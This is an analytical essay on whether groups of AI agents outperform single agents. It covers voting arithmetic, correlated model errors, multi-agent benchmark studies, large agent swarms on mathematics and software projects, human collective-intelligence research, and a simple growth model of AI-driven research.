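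accuracy of the majority = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 6 to 11

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* agents out of eleven. The total is about 75%, 15 percentage points better than any member. The Marquis de Condorcet applied this reasoning to juries in 1785. But the same reasoning shows that if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

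Agents that learned from much the same text will not make independent errors. As a simple model, suppose eleven agents, each right 60% of the time, decide by majority vote. With probability one half, they are all right or all wrong together, and the vote is only as accurate as one agent, at 60%. Otherwise their errors are independent, and the vote is right about 75% of the time. The overall accuracy is then ½ × 60% + ½ × 75%, or about 68%.

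| Number of agents | Independent errors | Shared draw half of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

With shared draws, increasing the team from 11 agents to 101 gains 11 points, and any number of further agents gains at most one more.

A team is less likely to beat its best member when that member is far above the average. If one agent is right 90% of the time, matching it by majority vote takes about forty independent agents that are each right 60% of the time. If those agents share half of their draws, no number of them will match it. Giving the better agents more votes would help, but only if somebody knows which agents are better.

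Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, and half the questions are of each kind. One agent averages 60%. Eleven agents voting get almost all the easy questions right but only 8% of the misleading ones, for an average of 54%. With more agents, the average approaches 50%.

### What a reliable checker changes

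Voting works only if the agents are usually right. If something can reliably recognise a correct answer, such as a program that verifies proofs, one correct answer is enough. When each agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, voting is hopeless, but with a checker, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds.

If each try has a small chance *p* of solving a problem, it takes about 3/*p* tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. That is 300 tries at 1%, 3,000 at 0.1% and three million at one in a million. Within this range, more tries can substitute for better agents and vice versa, because doubling each agent's chance halves the number of tries needed. Putting quality first is right only for problems where the chance is zero, or too small for anyone to run enough tries.

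It is hard to tell which problems more tries would never solve. After 300 failures on a problem, we can be fairly confident that the chance per try is below 1%, but it could be one in a thousand or zero. Across a collection of problems, the difference eventually shows up in the share solved. If half of the problems have a 1% chance per try and the other half have none, then 100 tries per problem solve 32% of the collection, 300 solve 48%, and no number of tries solves more than 50%.

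The checker must also be much better than the agents. Suppose the agents are right 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then about as likely to be wrong as right, and more tries don't improve those odds. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer would have a 91% chance of being right. Human experts are not always that strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems in mathematics. In *first proof submissions* (2026), the company says it first thought the attempt at the second problem was probably correct but later concluded that it was not.

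### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how similar different models' mistakes are. They compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and on a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

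Voting is especially vulnerable to agents choosing the same wrong answer. Suppose 40 of 100 agents answer a four-option question correctly. If the other 60 split evenly among the three wrong options, each option gets 20 votes and the correct answer wins. If more than 40 of those 60 choose the same wrong option, the correct answer loses.

Models from the same company, or with the same design, made more similar errors. More accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Some of this correlation may come from the tests. The few questions that the best models get wrong include some with mistakes in the answer key, where two good models would agree because both are right. But if the finding holds for real mistakes, using models from several companies protects against shared errors less than it seems to, and the protection weakens as the models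 improve.

### Diversity against ability

A well-known result seems to show that variety matters more than skill. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, simulated agents looking for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each agent had three step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with steps 3, 7 and 11 looks 3 places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, then tries 7 and 11, and continues until none of its steps leads to a higher value. In a group, the next agent takes over where the last one got stuck. A team of ten agents chosen at random reached an average value of about 94.5, and a team of the ten best individuals reached about 92.6. The best agents had similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

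Hong and Page also proved a theorem that people have often cited as mathematical proof that diversity beats ability. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is close to trivial. It assumes that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can improve on it. It also draws agents from a population with unlimited copies of each type, so if the population is large enough, the "best agents" are all copies of a single one. A large enough random group contains every type, including the best, and always reaches the best solution, while the copies all get stuck in the same places.

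Thompson is right that the theorem proves very little about human teams, since nobody can hire ten copies of one person. But AI developers routinely run many copies of their best model, so they really can choose between a team of copies and a diverse team, as the theorem assumes.

Two other assumptions fit AI less well. Hong and Page's agents always do the same thing from the same starting point, while copies of a language model vary because the model picks its words partly at random. Every agent in the simulation can also see which of two points is higher, which amounts to having a perfect checker. Without one, a group cannot tell whether a newcomer's suggestion is an improvement.

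### A comparison at equal computation

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested real teams on tasks that require an agent to use tools and react to the results. (This is Yubin Kim, not the Kim who studied reasoning traces or the one who measured correlated errors.) In the version they revised in April 2026, they compared 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five arrangements:

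- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together;
- agents with an orchestrator that also checks their results;
- agents that debate with one another until they agree;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

Each team consisted of copies of one model, except in some tests of mixed teams. The single agent had the same reasoning budget as the whole team. The table shows the relative change in average success rate for two of the arrangements, compared with the single agent.

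| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. A single agent has to do these one after another and tends not to get far with any of them. The Minecraft tasks don't have separate parts like these. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the grid and finished. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything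 necessary.

Debating agents did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged across all tasks and kinds of team, using a team did not improve performance (−0.3%).

The program that joined the independent agents' outputs did not count votes or compare answers. Their poor results show what happens when nobody combines the work properly, so they are not evidence against majority voting.

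### The 45% threshold and the 17-fold errors

Two figures from this work are easy to misread. The first is that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The idea is sensible, since an agent that already does well leaves less to gain while coordination costs as much as before. The exact figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, in which the benefit of adding agents depends on

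0.040 − 0.236 × (the single agent's score, in standard deviations from the average)

This reaches zero at 0.17 standard deviations above the average, or about 45% success. But the first number is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number is exactly right, the break-even point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. And when Kim and colleagues accounted for all the results coming from only six benchmarks, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant.

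The 45% rule still made the right prediction for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. It failed for the office tasks, where debating agents improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. I would treat 45% as a rough guide and a reason to test a single agent first.

The second figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these numbers from records of the agents' work, to measure how much extra work their coordination failures cause. The numbers don't measure how many more tasks fail. A single agent failed 53% of tasks, independent agents 63%, and agents with an orchestrator 54%. An orchestrator does catch some kinds of mistake. Agents that worked alone forgot or left out something relevant in 16% to 25% of cases, and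 an orchestrator reduced this to about 8%.

The full equation explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add almost nothing to the predictions of success rates. The full equation is better at ranking the five arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% for guessing.

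### What small budgets leave out

Each trial used an average of about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 3,600 words. Four agents splitting that would get about 900 words each, so it is unsurprising that they perform worse when they also have to communicate. With millions of tokens, a single agent might run out of useful things to do or lose track of what it has done, and a team would help more.

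The budgets also may not have been equal. Single agents and agents with an orchestrator had nearly the same success rate, yet Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per token for single agents. Both can be true only if the matched budget leaves something out, perhaps the messages between agents. In that case, the teams used more computation but did no better on average.

The largest teams had nine agents. Teams of one of Google's older models did best with seven, while debating teams of a stronger model did best with fewer. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with about seven for one agent. For 10,000 agents, it predicts more than 20 million turns. The formula isn't reliable that far beyond the team sizes tested, but it shows why the agents in a large team cannot all talk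 to each other.

Mixing models did not reliably improve the teams. Among 13 mixed teams on the web research task, those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. This is a small test on one benchmark, but it fits Thompson's argument better than Hong and Page's. A weaker model helps only if it is right where the stronger one is wrong and the team can recognise when this happens.

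### Why debate adds so little to a vote

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a plain vote beat debate by about three points. Their 2025 paper *Debate or Vote* offers a theory of why, in which each agent's belief shifts towards the answers it reads. Under their assumptions, as many agents move from right to wrong during a debate as from wrong to right, so on average an agent is no more likely to be right afterwards.

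A toy example shows how this can make a majority vote less accurate. Five agents answer yes-or-no questions independently. Each is right 60% of the time, and their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen member (possibly itself) before the vote, each is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 64% of the time. The majority does worse because copying makes the answers less varied and no longer independent, without adding any information.

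Real agents give reasons, and debate should help when good reasons are more persuasive than bad ones. An agent that has miscounted may see its mistake once another points it out. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that arrangements in which agents check one another reduced factual errors by 23% on average, and by 31% in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to verify. But on questions where agents cannot tell a good argument from a confident one, we should expect debate to do no better than the toy version. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work by Smit and others, in which debate did not reliably beat taking several answers from one model and choosing the most common.

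### Large teams on long projects

Large teams have a better chance on software projects, because these projects take longer than one agent can work without losing track and come with tests. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini (2026) had 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. With no orchestrator, each agent claimed a task by writing a file, did the work and moved on to the next. After nearly 2,000 sessions and about $20,000 of computing, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system.

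While there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, each agent could work on a different one. But building Linux was one big task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini split the task up by using an existing compiler known to work. It built most of Linux, and the agents' compiler built only a random selection of files. If the result failed, the fault had to be in those files, which gave each agent a different bug to fix.

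*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes a similar experience at the software company Cursor. When twenty agents of equal status coordinated through a shared file, they did about as much work as two or three, mostly because they were waiting for one another. The company did better with planners that created tasks and workers that carried them out. Neither project compared its team with a single agent on the same budget, so they show that teams can finish long projects, but not that teams do it better than one agent. Whether such teams could speed up AI research depends on how much of that research can run in parallel.

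### Who solved the mathematics problems of 2026?

Large numbers of agents should be most likely to succeed in mathematics, because it has the best way to check their work. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a thousand wrong attempts cost money but do no other harm.

The results of August 2026 did not need large numbers of agents. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for an existing model, or $200 per problem. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated them into Lean.

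In September OpenAI took the opposite approach to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and carried a million-dollar prize. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the equations can break down. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI launched agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others after hearing rumours on 1 September that two had been solved. The agents had the Navier–Stokes solution about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

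TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the number of agents at 10,000. If all of them had run the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, or about a hundred years. According to *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, the agents worked in a cycle of construction, correction and verification rather than only making separate attempts.

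This is the most impressive result so far from a large team of agents, but it is not clear that the problem required one. OpenAI said it tried the problem partly because of a "step change" in its internal model. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had also worked on the problem for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison reports that OpenAI's approach was similar to theirs. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI said the model did not look up user data, but he did not get an answer about training. If the drafts did reach the model, Buckmaster, Alpöge and their AI assistants deserve some of the credit for the swarm's speed.

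### What ran behind the 722 manuscripts

A month later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The company said that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Scientific American contrasted this with the Navier–Stokes swarm, which had cost millions of dollars in computing (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*).

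Each result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation on average. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) use the company's figures to estimate, very roughly, that this amounts to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result, which rules out 10,000 agents on each problem. Even 1 million tokens is about 200 times the budget in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

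A single prompt does not rule out a small team. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 Pro in 2025, it said the model used parallel computation while working on an answer. If the new model does the same, one prompt may have started several lines of reasoning. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot settle the question for the rest.

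The most famous result in the collection is a 199-page proof that rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might have been, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI said that the proof did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computation.

Some of the manuscripts also build on one another. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the release. Perhaps one run produced several of these papers, but it seems more likely that some runs started from what others had proved. That would make the collection a little like a scientific literature, in which each contributor works alone but uses earlier results. People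 who think intelligence is social could fairly cite this as an example, even if a single agent wrote each paper.

The model solved or made progress on 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. If every problem had the same 9% chance per try, about thirty tries at each would produce a solution or progress on nearly all of them. The model far more likely had a good chance on some problems and almost none on most of the others. Running it again on the problems it failed would show how many of those failures were bad luck, and so how much extra attempts can still add.

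Nobody has reported how the best single agent would have done on Navier–Stokes with the whole budget. The same comparison was missing from Kasparov's game against the World. The October results make it more plausible that one agent could have reached the Navier–Stokes result, since by then a single prompt was enough to solve hundreds of open problems. But the two hardest results OpenAI has described, Navier–Stokes and the zeta function, both took more than a single prompt.

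## Measuring the intelligence of a group

The software teams and the Navier–Stokes swarm each worked on one kind of problem. A group that is good at one task may be poor at another, so to call it intelligent we need a measure that covers many tasks, as an IQ test does for a person. The measure also has to capture something that the members' own scores don't, because if a group's results depended only on how clever its members are, testing the members would be enough.

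### One factor behind many tasks

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. IQ researchers summarise this tendency with a single number, known as general intelligence or *g*. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar number in groups and called it *c*.

In their first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. Each group thought of uses for a brick, solved visual puzzles, discussed a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text against the clock. It then played checkers against a computer. The factor comes from the first five tasks:

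1. Score every group on every task, and rescale the scores so that each task has the same spread.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the task scores vary as much as possible from group to group. This sum is the first factor, and a group's value on it is its *c* score.
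4. Work out how much of the total variation the first factor accounts for, and compare it with the next factor.

If all *k* tasks have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first factor's share is:

share = (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

If the five tasks were unrelated, the first factor would account for 20% of the variance, which is one task's share. The average correlation in the study was 0.28, for which the formula gives 42%. The first factor actually accounted for 43%, and the next for 18%. Modest correlations between tasks are therefore enough to produce a "general factor" of this size. But it is as large as the first factor in ordinary IQ tests, which usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

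A second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave almost the same figure, 44%. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* also found the factor in groups that could only type to each other, as AI agents do. It accounted for 41% of the variation among those groups and 49% among groups that met face to face.

A group's *c* score predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.18 for the average intelligence of its members and 0.13 for the intelligence of its most intelligent member. Across both studies, average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with *c*, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation in *c* (the square of the correlation).

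Woolley and colleagues found better predictors in how the members behaved towards each other. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and worse if a few people took most of the speaking turns (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better (0.23), largely because the women scored higher on the emotion-reading test.

The *c* score ranks groups against other groups. It doesn't compare a group with its own best member, so a group with a high score may still fail the usual test of collective intelligence.

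### How much comes from the members

The evidence that members' intelligence hardly matters is weaker than these figures suggest. In the first study, people took half of a standard puzzle test alone, and the groups solved puzzles of the same kind together. The members' average score had a correlation of only 0.19 with the group's score. It would be surprising if skill at these puzzles mattered so little, and with only 40 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47.

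The second study included an architectural design task. Intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with performance among people who worked alone, while average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with performance among groups. This drop doesn't need a social explanation, because group averages vary less than individual scores. In randomly formed groups of three, high and low scores offset each other, so average IQ varies only about 58% as much as individual IQ. If intelligence helped groups exactly as much as it helps individuals, and everything else varied as much as before, the correlation would still fall from 0.33 to about 0.20.

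Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a far larger role for individual ability. In their work with 312 people, described in the blog post *Want a smart team?* (2017), individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Much of the gap between 2% and 80% may come from the choice of tasks. Bates and Gupta used problems from conventional IQ tests. Once one member solves such a problem, the others can often adopt the answer. This helps less when a group has to divide up a shopping trip or type a text together.

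*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combines the studies that tested how well *c* predicted a group's performance on a later task. The correlation with performance was 0.26 for *c* (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.06 for average IQ (−0.08 to 0.20). Average IQ was a better predictor in the wider literature, which weakens the apparent support for Woolley and colleagues. Its correlation with group performance was 0.28 in three earlier meta-analyses that were not about *c*, which is about the same as the correlation for *c* here.

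Rowe and colleagues also noticed that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The correlation between average IQ and *c* was 0.10 in the collaborators' studies and 0.32 in the independent ones. About 80% of all the samples were too small to reliably detect effects of the expected size. They also discuss Credé and Howardson's reanalysis of data from 487 groups, which concluded that a general factor explains little of the variation across a wide range of tasks. A later paper, *High-performing teams*, found that three social predictors, turn-taking, reading emotions and the share of women, had no significant link to group scores.

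The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for the general factor *c*. How a group collaborated was the best predictor of its score, followed by the members' individual skill and then the group's make-up. Collaboration was about twice as important as skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021).

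That ranking deserves some caution. Researchers can only measure collaboration by observing a group at work, so the measure is closer to the group's final score than a test each member takes alone, and it would be expected to predict that score better. Woolley was also one of the researchers, so the analysis doesn't resolve the concern about independent replication. The same data may also reflect more than one ability. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed the same number of studies, people and groups and found strong support for a hierarchy with three factors, which they call collective memory, attention and reasoning.

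The type of task may explain part of the dispute. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, cite a comparison of earlier studies that found a single general factor only for tasks with a clear route to one correct answer. Individual intelligence usually helps groups most on these tasks. The comparison found no such factor for open-ended tasks, where the case for social skill seems strongest.

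A group can even score highly without any interaction. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took an IQ test alone and averaged 122. The researchers then sorted the answers into imaginary groups of twelve and took each group's most common answer to each question. These groups averaged 145. The gain again comes from the arithmetic of voting, so a high group score is not enough to show that working together helped.

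Based on the human evidence, I think both collaboration and members' ability affect how well groups do, but nobody has shown that groups have a general intelligence largely independent of their members'. If AI teams are similar, better models should usually make better teams.

### Information that no member has alone

Human studies can never hold ability exactly constant, because no two people are the same. Copies of an AI model avoid this problem. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used groups of copies to test whether ten agents together have any structure beyond that of the individual agents.

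The method comes from information theory, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information needed to settle a fair coin toss. Suppose two agents each toss a coin, and the group wins if the coins match. Seeing only one coin leaves the chance of a win at 50%, so either coin alone gives zero bits about the result. Seeing both gives one bit, which is called "synergistic" because it is available only from the two coins together.

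Information can also be redundant. If two agents have read the same weather forecast, either of them can tell you whether to expect rain, and asking the second adds nothing. In general:

information from A and B together = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergistic

Synergy in a group shows only that studying the members one at a time would miss something. Coins can have synergy too, so it is not a sign of sophisticated thought, as Riedl also points out.

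Riedl's agents played a guessing game in which each agent named a whole number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not send messages or see one another's guesses, and they did not know how many agents were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard because agents that think alike overcorrect. Suppose the target is 200 and ten agents each guess 25. The total is 250, too high, so they all go down to 15. Now the total is 150, too low, and they all go back up. If five of them had stayed at 25 while the other five moved to 15, they would have hit the target. The group needs its members to react differently to the same feedback.

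In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, a group of 15 would have little more than a third the odds of a group of three. Making the agents' outputs more random helped, presumably because it kept them from all making the same move at once.

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten agents, 200 for each of three prompts. The first prompt only explained the game. The second also gave every agent an invented identity, with a job, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

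One of Riedl's tests compares the whole group with its parts:

surplus = information in the group's current error about its next error − the sum of the information in each member's current guess about that next error

A positive surplus means that the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members, taken separately, can explain. The test is conservative because if ten agents carry the same information, the formula subtracts it ten times. To see how large a surplus could arise by chance, Riedl repeated the calculation on shuffled records, for example by shifting each agent's guesses in time so that they no longer lined up with the others'.

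Across all 600 groups, the surplus was larger than chance would explain, and this held for each of the three prompts. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant by the usual test, fewer than the 5% or so expected by chance. The evidence must therefore come from a slight tendency spread over many groups, and it would be hard to identify any one group that clearly had synergy.

The third prompt changed the groups' behaviour most. Under it, the guesses of three members together helped to predict the group's next error, while under the other prompts they predicted almost nothing. But the third member's guesses added nothing to those of the most informative pair. The agents were mostly following the shared feedback, which made their guesses redundant rather than synergistic. They also took on more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others.

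Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both did better. Riedl interprets this as a need for shared goals as well as complementary roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) makes the stronger claim that performance improves only when both are present. One statistical interaction (p = 0.014) in one game is limited evidence for such a general claim.

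Of four other models, three did about as well as GPT-4.1, while the fourth, a small Llama model, mostly failed to stop overshooting. One of the three was Qwen3, a reasoning model, but its agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do.

Riedl's method can test whether a group is more than a collection of separate agents, but finding out whether that is useful requires comparing the group with a single agent. The experiment was not meant to show that a team beats one agent. In this game a team wouldn't, because a lone agent that named the total itself could halve the range after each answer and soon find the target.

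### Two million agents with nobody in charge

Riedl's agents had to answer in every round, but agents on Moltbook can ignore each other. Li and colleagues tested whether collective intelligence would appear there anyway. They added "probing agents" that looked like ordinary members but posted tasks with known answers. These agents did not steer the discussion that followed.

The tasks had three tiers, and success at each was supposed to require the abilities tested by the one below:

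- **Joint reasoning:** The agents posted questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields.
- **Combining information:** They posted school arithmetic problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. For example, a post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years. One comment said that she played 40 games a year, and another that she scored 21 points a game.
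- **Basic interaction:** They posted a number and a rule such as "count up in twos", and the next agent only had to write the next number.

| Tier | Posts | Posts without a reply | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | 4 discussions contained a correct answer |
| Combining information | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies continued the count correctly |

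On the hard questions, the network's success rate was 0.19% if one correct comment was enough, and 0.14% if the discussion as a whole had to reach the answer. Two of the most capable models that ran the network's agents did far better alone: GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%.

Most of that difference comes from questions that received no comments. Only 35 received any, and a correct comment appeared in four of those discussions. On the same 35 questions, GPT-5.2 alone answered five correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. The gap is therefore only one to three questions, though this is still no sign of collective intelligence. Li and colleagues classed 76.5% of the comments as superficial or irrelevant, and many offered praise or expressed interest without attempting the problem.

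Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. These changes are too small to interpret. Each of the 35 questions is worth 2.9 percentage points, and without hints GPT-5.2 got five right in one run and three in another.

The arithmetic problems are more informative. Of the 17 replies, 12 tried to solve the problem, and 11 of those were right. The agents could combine facts from different comments but seldom tried. A separate analysis of ordinary posts showed the same pattern. Popular posts attracted more agents, but most left a single generic reply, and conversations rarely went beyond one round. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse and shallow interaction is the main obstacle, and their results support this explanation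 better than one based on a lack of ability.

This is a clear counterexample to the idea that enough capable agents will become collectively intelligent, or produce general intelligence, just by sharing a network. Evans and colleagues don't hold that view, since they expect a group's rules and roles to matter. The patchwork hypothesis doesn't require it either, because agents in a market would be paid to respond.

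We can learn little about organised teams from this test. Agents under an orchestrator cannot ignore a task as Moltbook's agents can, and the agents in the compiler project, unlike Moltbook's, had a common job to finish. Li and colleagues also did not run the test on people. An exam question from a stranger on a human social network might get few serious answers too, and that would not show that humans are incapable of collective intelligence.

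### Conventions without a leader

The lack of a leader cannot by itself explain what happened on Moltbook. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, repeatedly paired agents and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained if they chose the same name and lost if they did not. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and could not see what the whole population was doing, yet the population settled on a single name.

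Agents can converge on one name without anyone planning it. If slightly more agents use one name by chance, agents that choose it will match their partners slightly more often. Others then have a reason to switch to it, which makes it even more common.

Writing the next number in a sequence is no harder than choosing a name, but the agents in the naming game always had a partner, a reason to agree and immediate feedback. Moltbook's agents had none of these. They may therefore need incentives more than they need a leader, at least for simple coordination.

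Agreeing on a name, however, is much easier than solving a problem, because any name will do as long as everyone uses it. A population can therefore succeed without knowing anything. The same process could spread a wrong answer if agents gained from agreeing and nothing checked whether they were right.

The populations also tended to favour particular names even when individual agents showed no preference. The bias came from the repeated interactions, so testing each agent alone would not have revealed it.

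## Would improvement compound in a population of AI researchers?

Good's and Chalmers's arguments for an intelligence explosion can be adapted to a research community, such as the people and AI agents at a laboratory. For an explosion to happen there, each advance has to enlarge or improve the community enough for the next one to come sooner.

A larger community makes faster progress, but researchers get in each other's way and make the easiest discoveries first. Progress speeds up only if the community grows fast enough to overcome both effects.

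### A model of research on a fixed stock of chips

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Let *N* be the number of researchers. A simple growth model is:

growth rate of *A* = *N*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for the efficiency lost when researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, the rate of progress rises with the square root of the workforce, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

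The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half their previous percentage rate.

When all the researchers are human, better software does not create more of them, and growth slows unless the laboratory keeps hiring. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling *A* then lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so *N* rises in proportion to *A*, and with suitable units:

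growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. In the table, the first doubling of efficiency always takes a year.

| λ | β | Eleventh doubling takes | Time until *A* is about 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 years | 20 years |

In the first row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must stop applying at some point. In the last row, the AI researchers still achieve a great deal, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

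The model includes the number of researchers but not their ability. If better software also makes each researcher more able, that part of the gain avoids the loss from working in parallel, because a researcher who becomes twice as good doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Improvement therefore compounds more easily by making researchers more able than by adding more of them, which favours the view that the single system is decisive.

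### Steps that have to wait

If some research steps have to follow one another, they limit how much a larger workforce can speed up the work. The bottlenecks that Chollet and Yudkowsky disagreed about are limits of the same kind. If 10% of a job cannot be divided, ten equally good workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, and no team can be more than ten times as fast. Setting λ at 0.5 leaves out this limit, since it implies that a large enough workforce could make research go as fast as anyone liked.

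In AI research, a long training run is an obvious step of this kind, since researchers may need its result before they can plan the next one. A laboratory can run many projects at once, so the limit is on how quickly it gets each result rather than how many it gets. But in an intelligence explosion each generation helps to build the next, so a delay in one generation can delay those that follow.

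Adding copies does not shorten these steps. Faster thinking can shorten a chain of reasoning, and a better training method can produce the same ability in a shorter run. Without such improvements, the limit would eventually stop the acceleration, even in a community where λ started well above β.

### Chips for experiments

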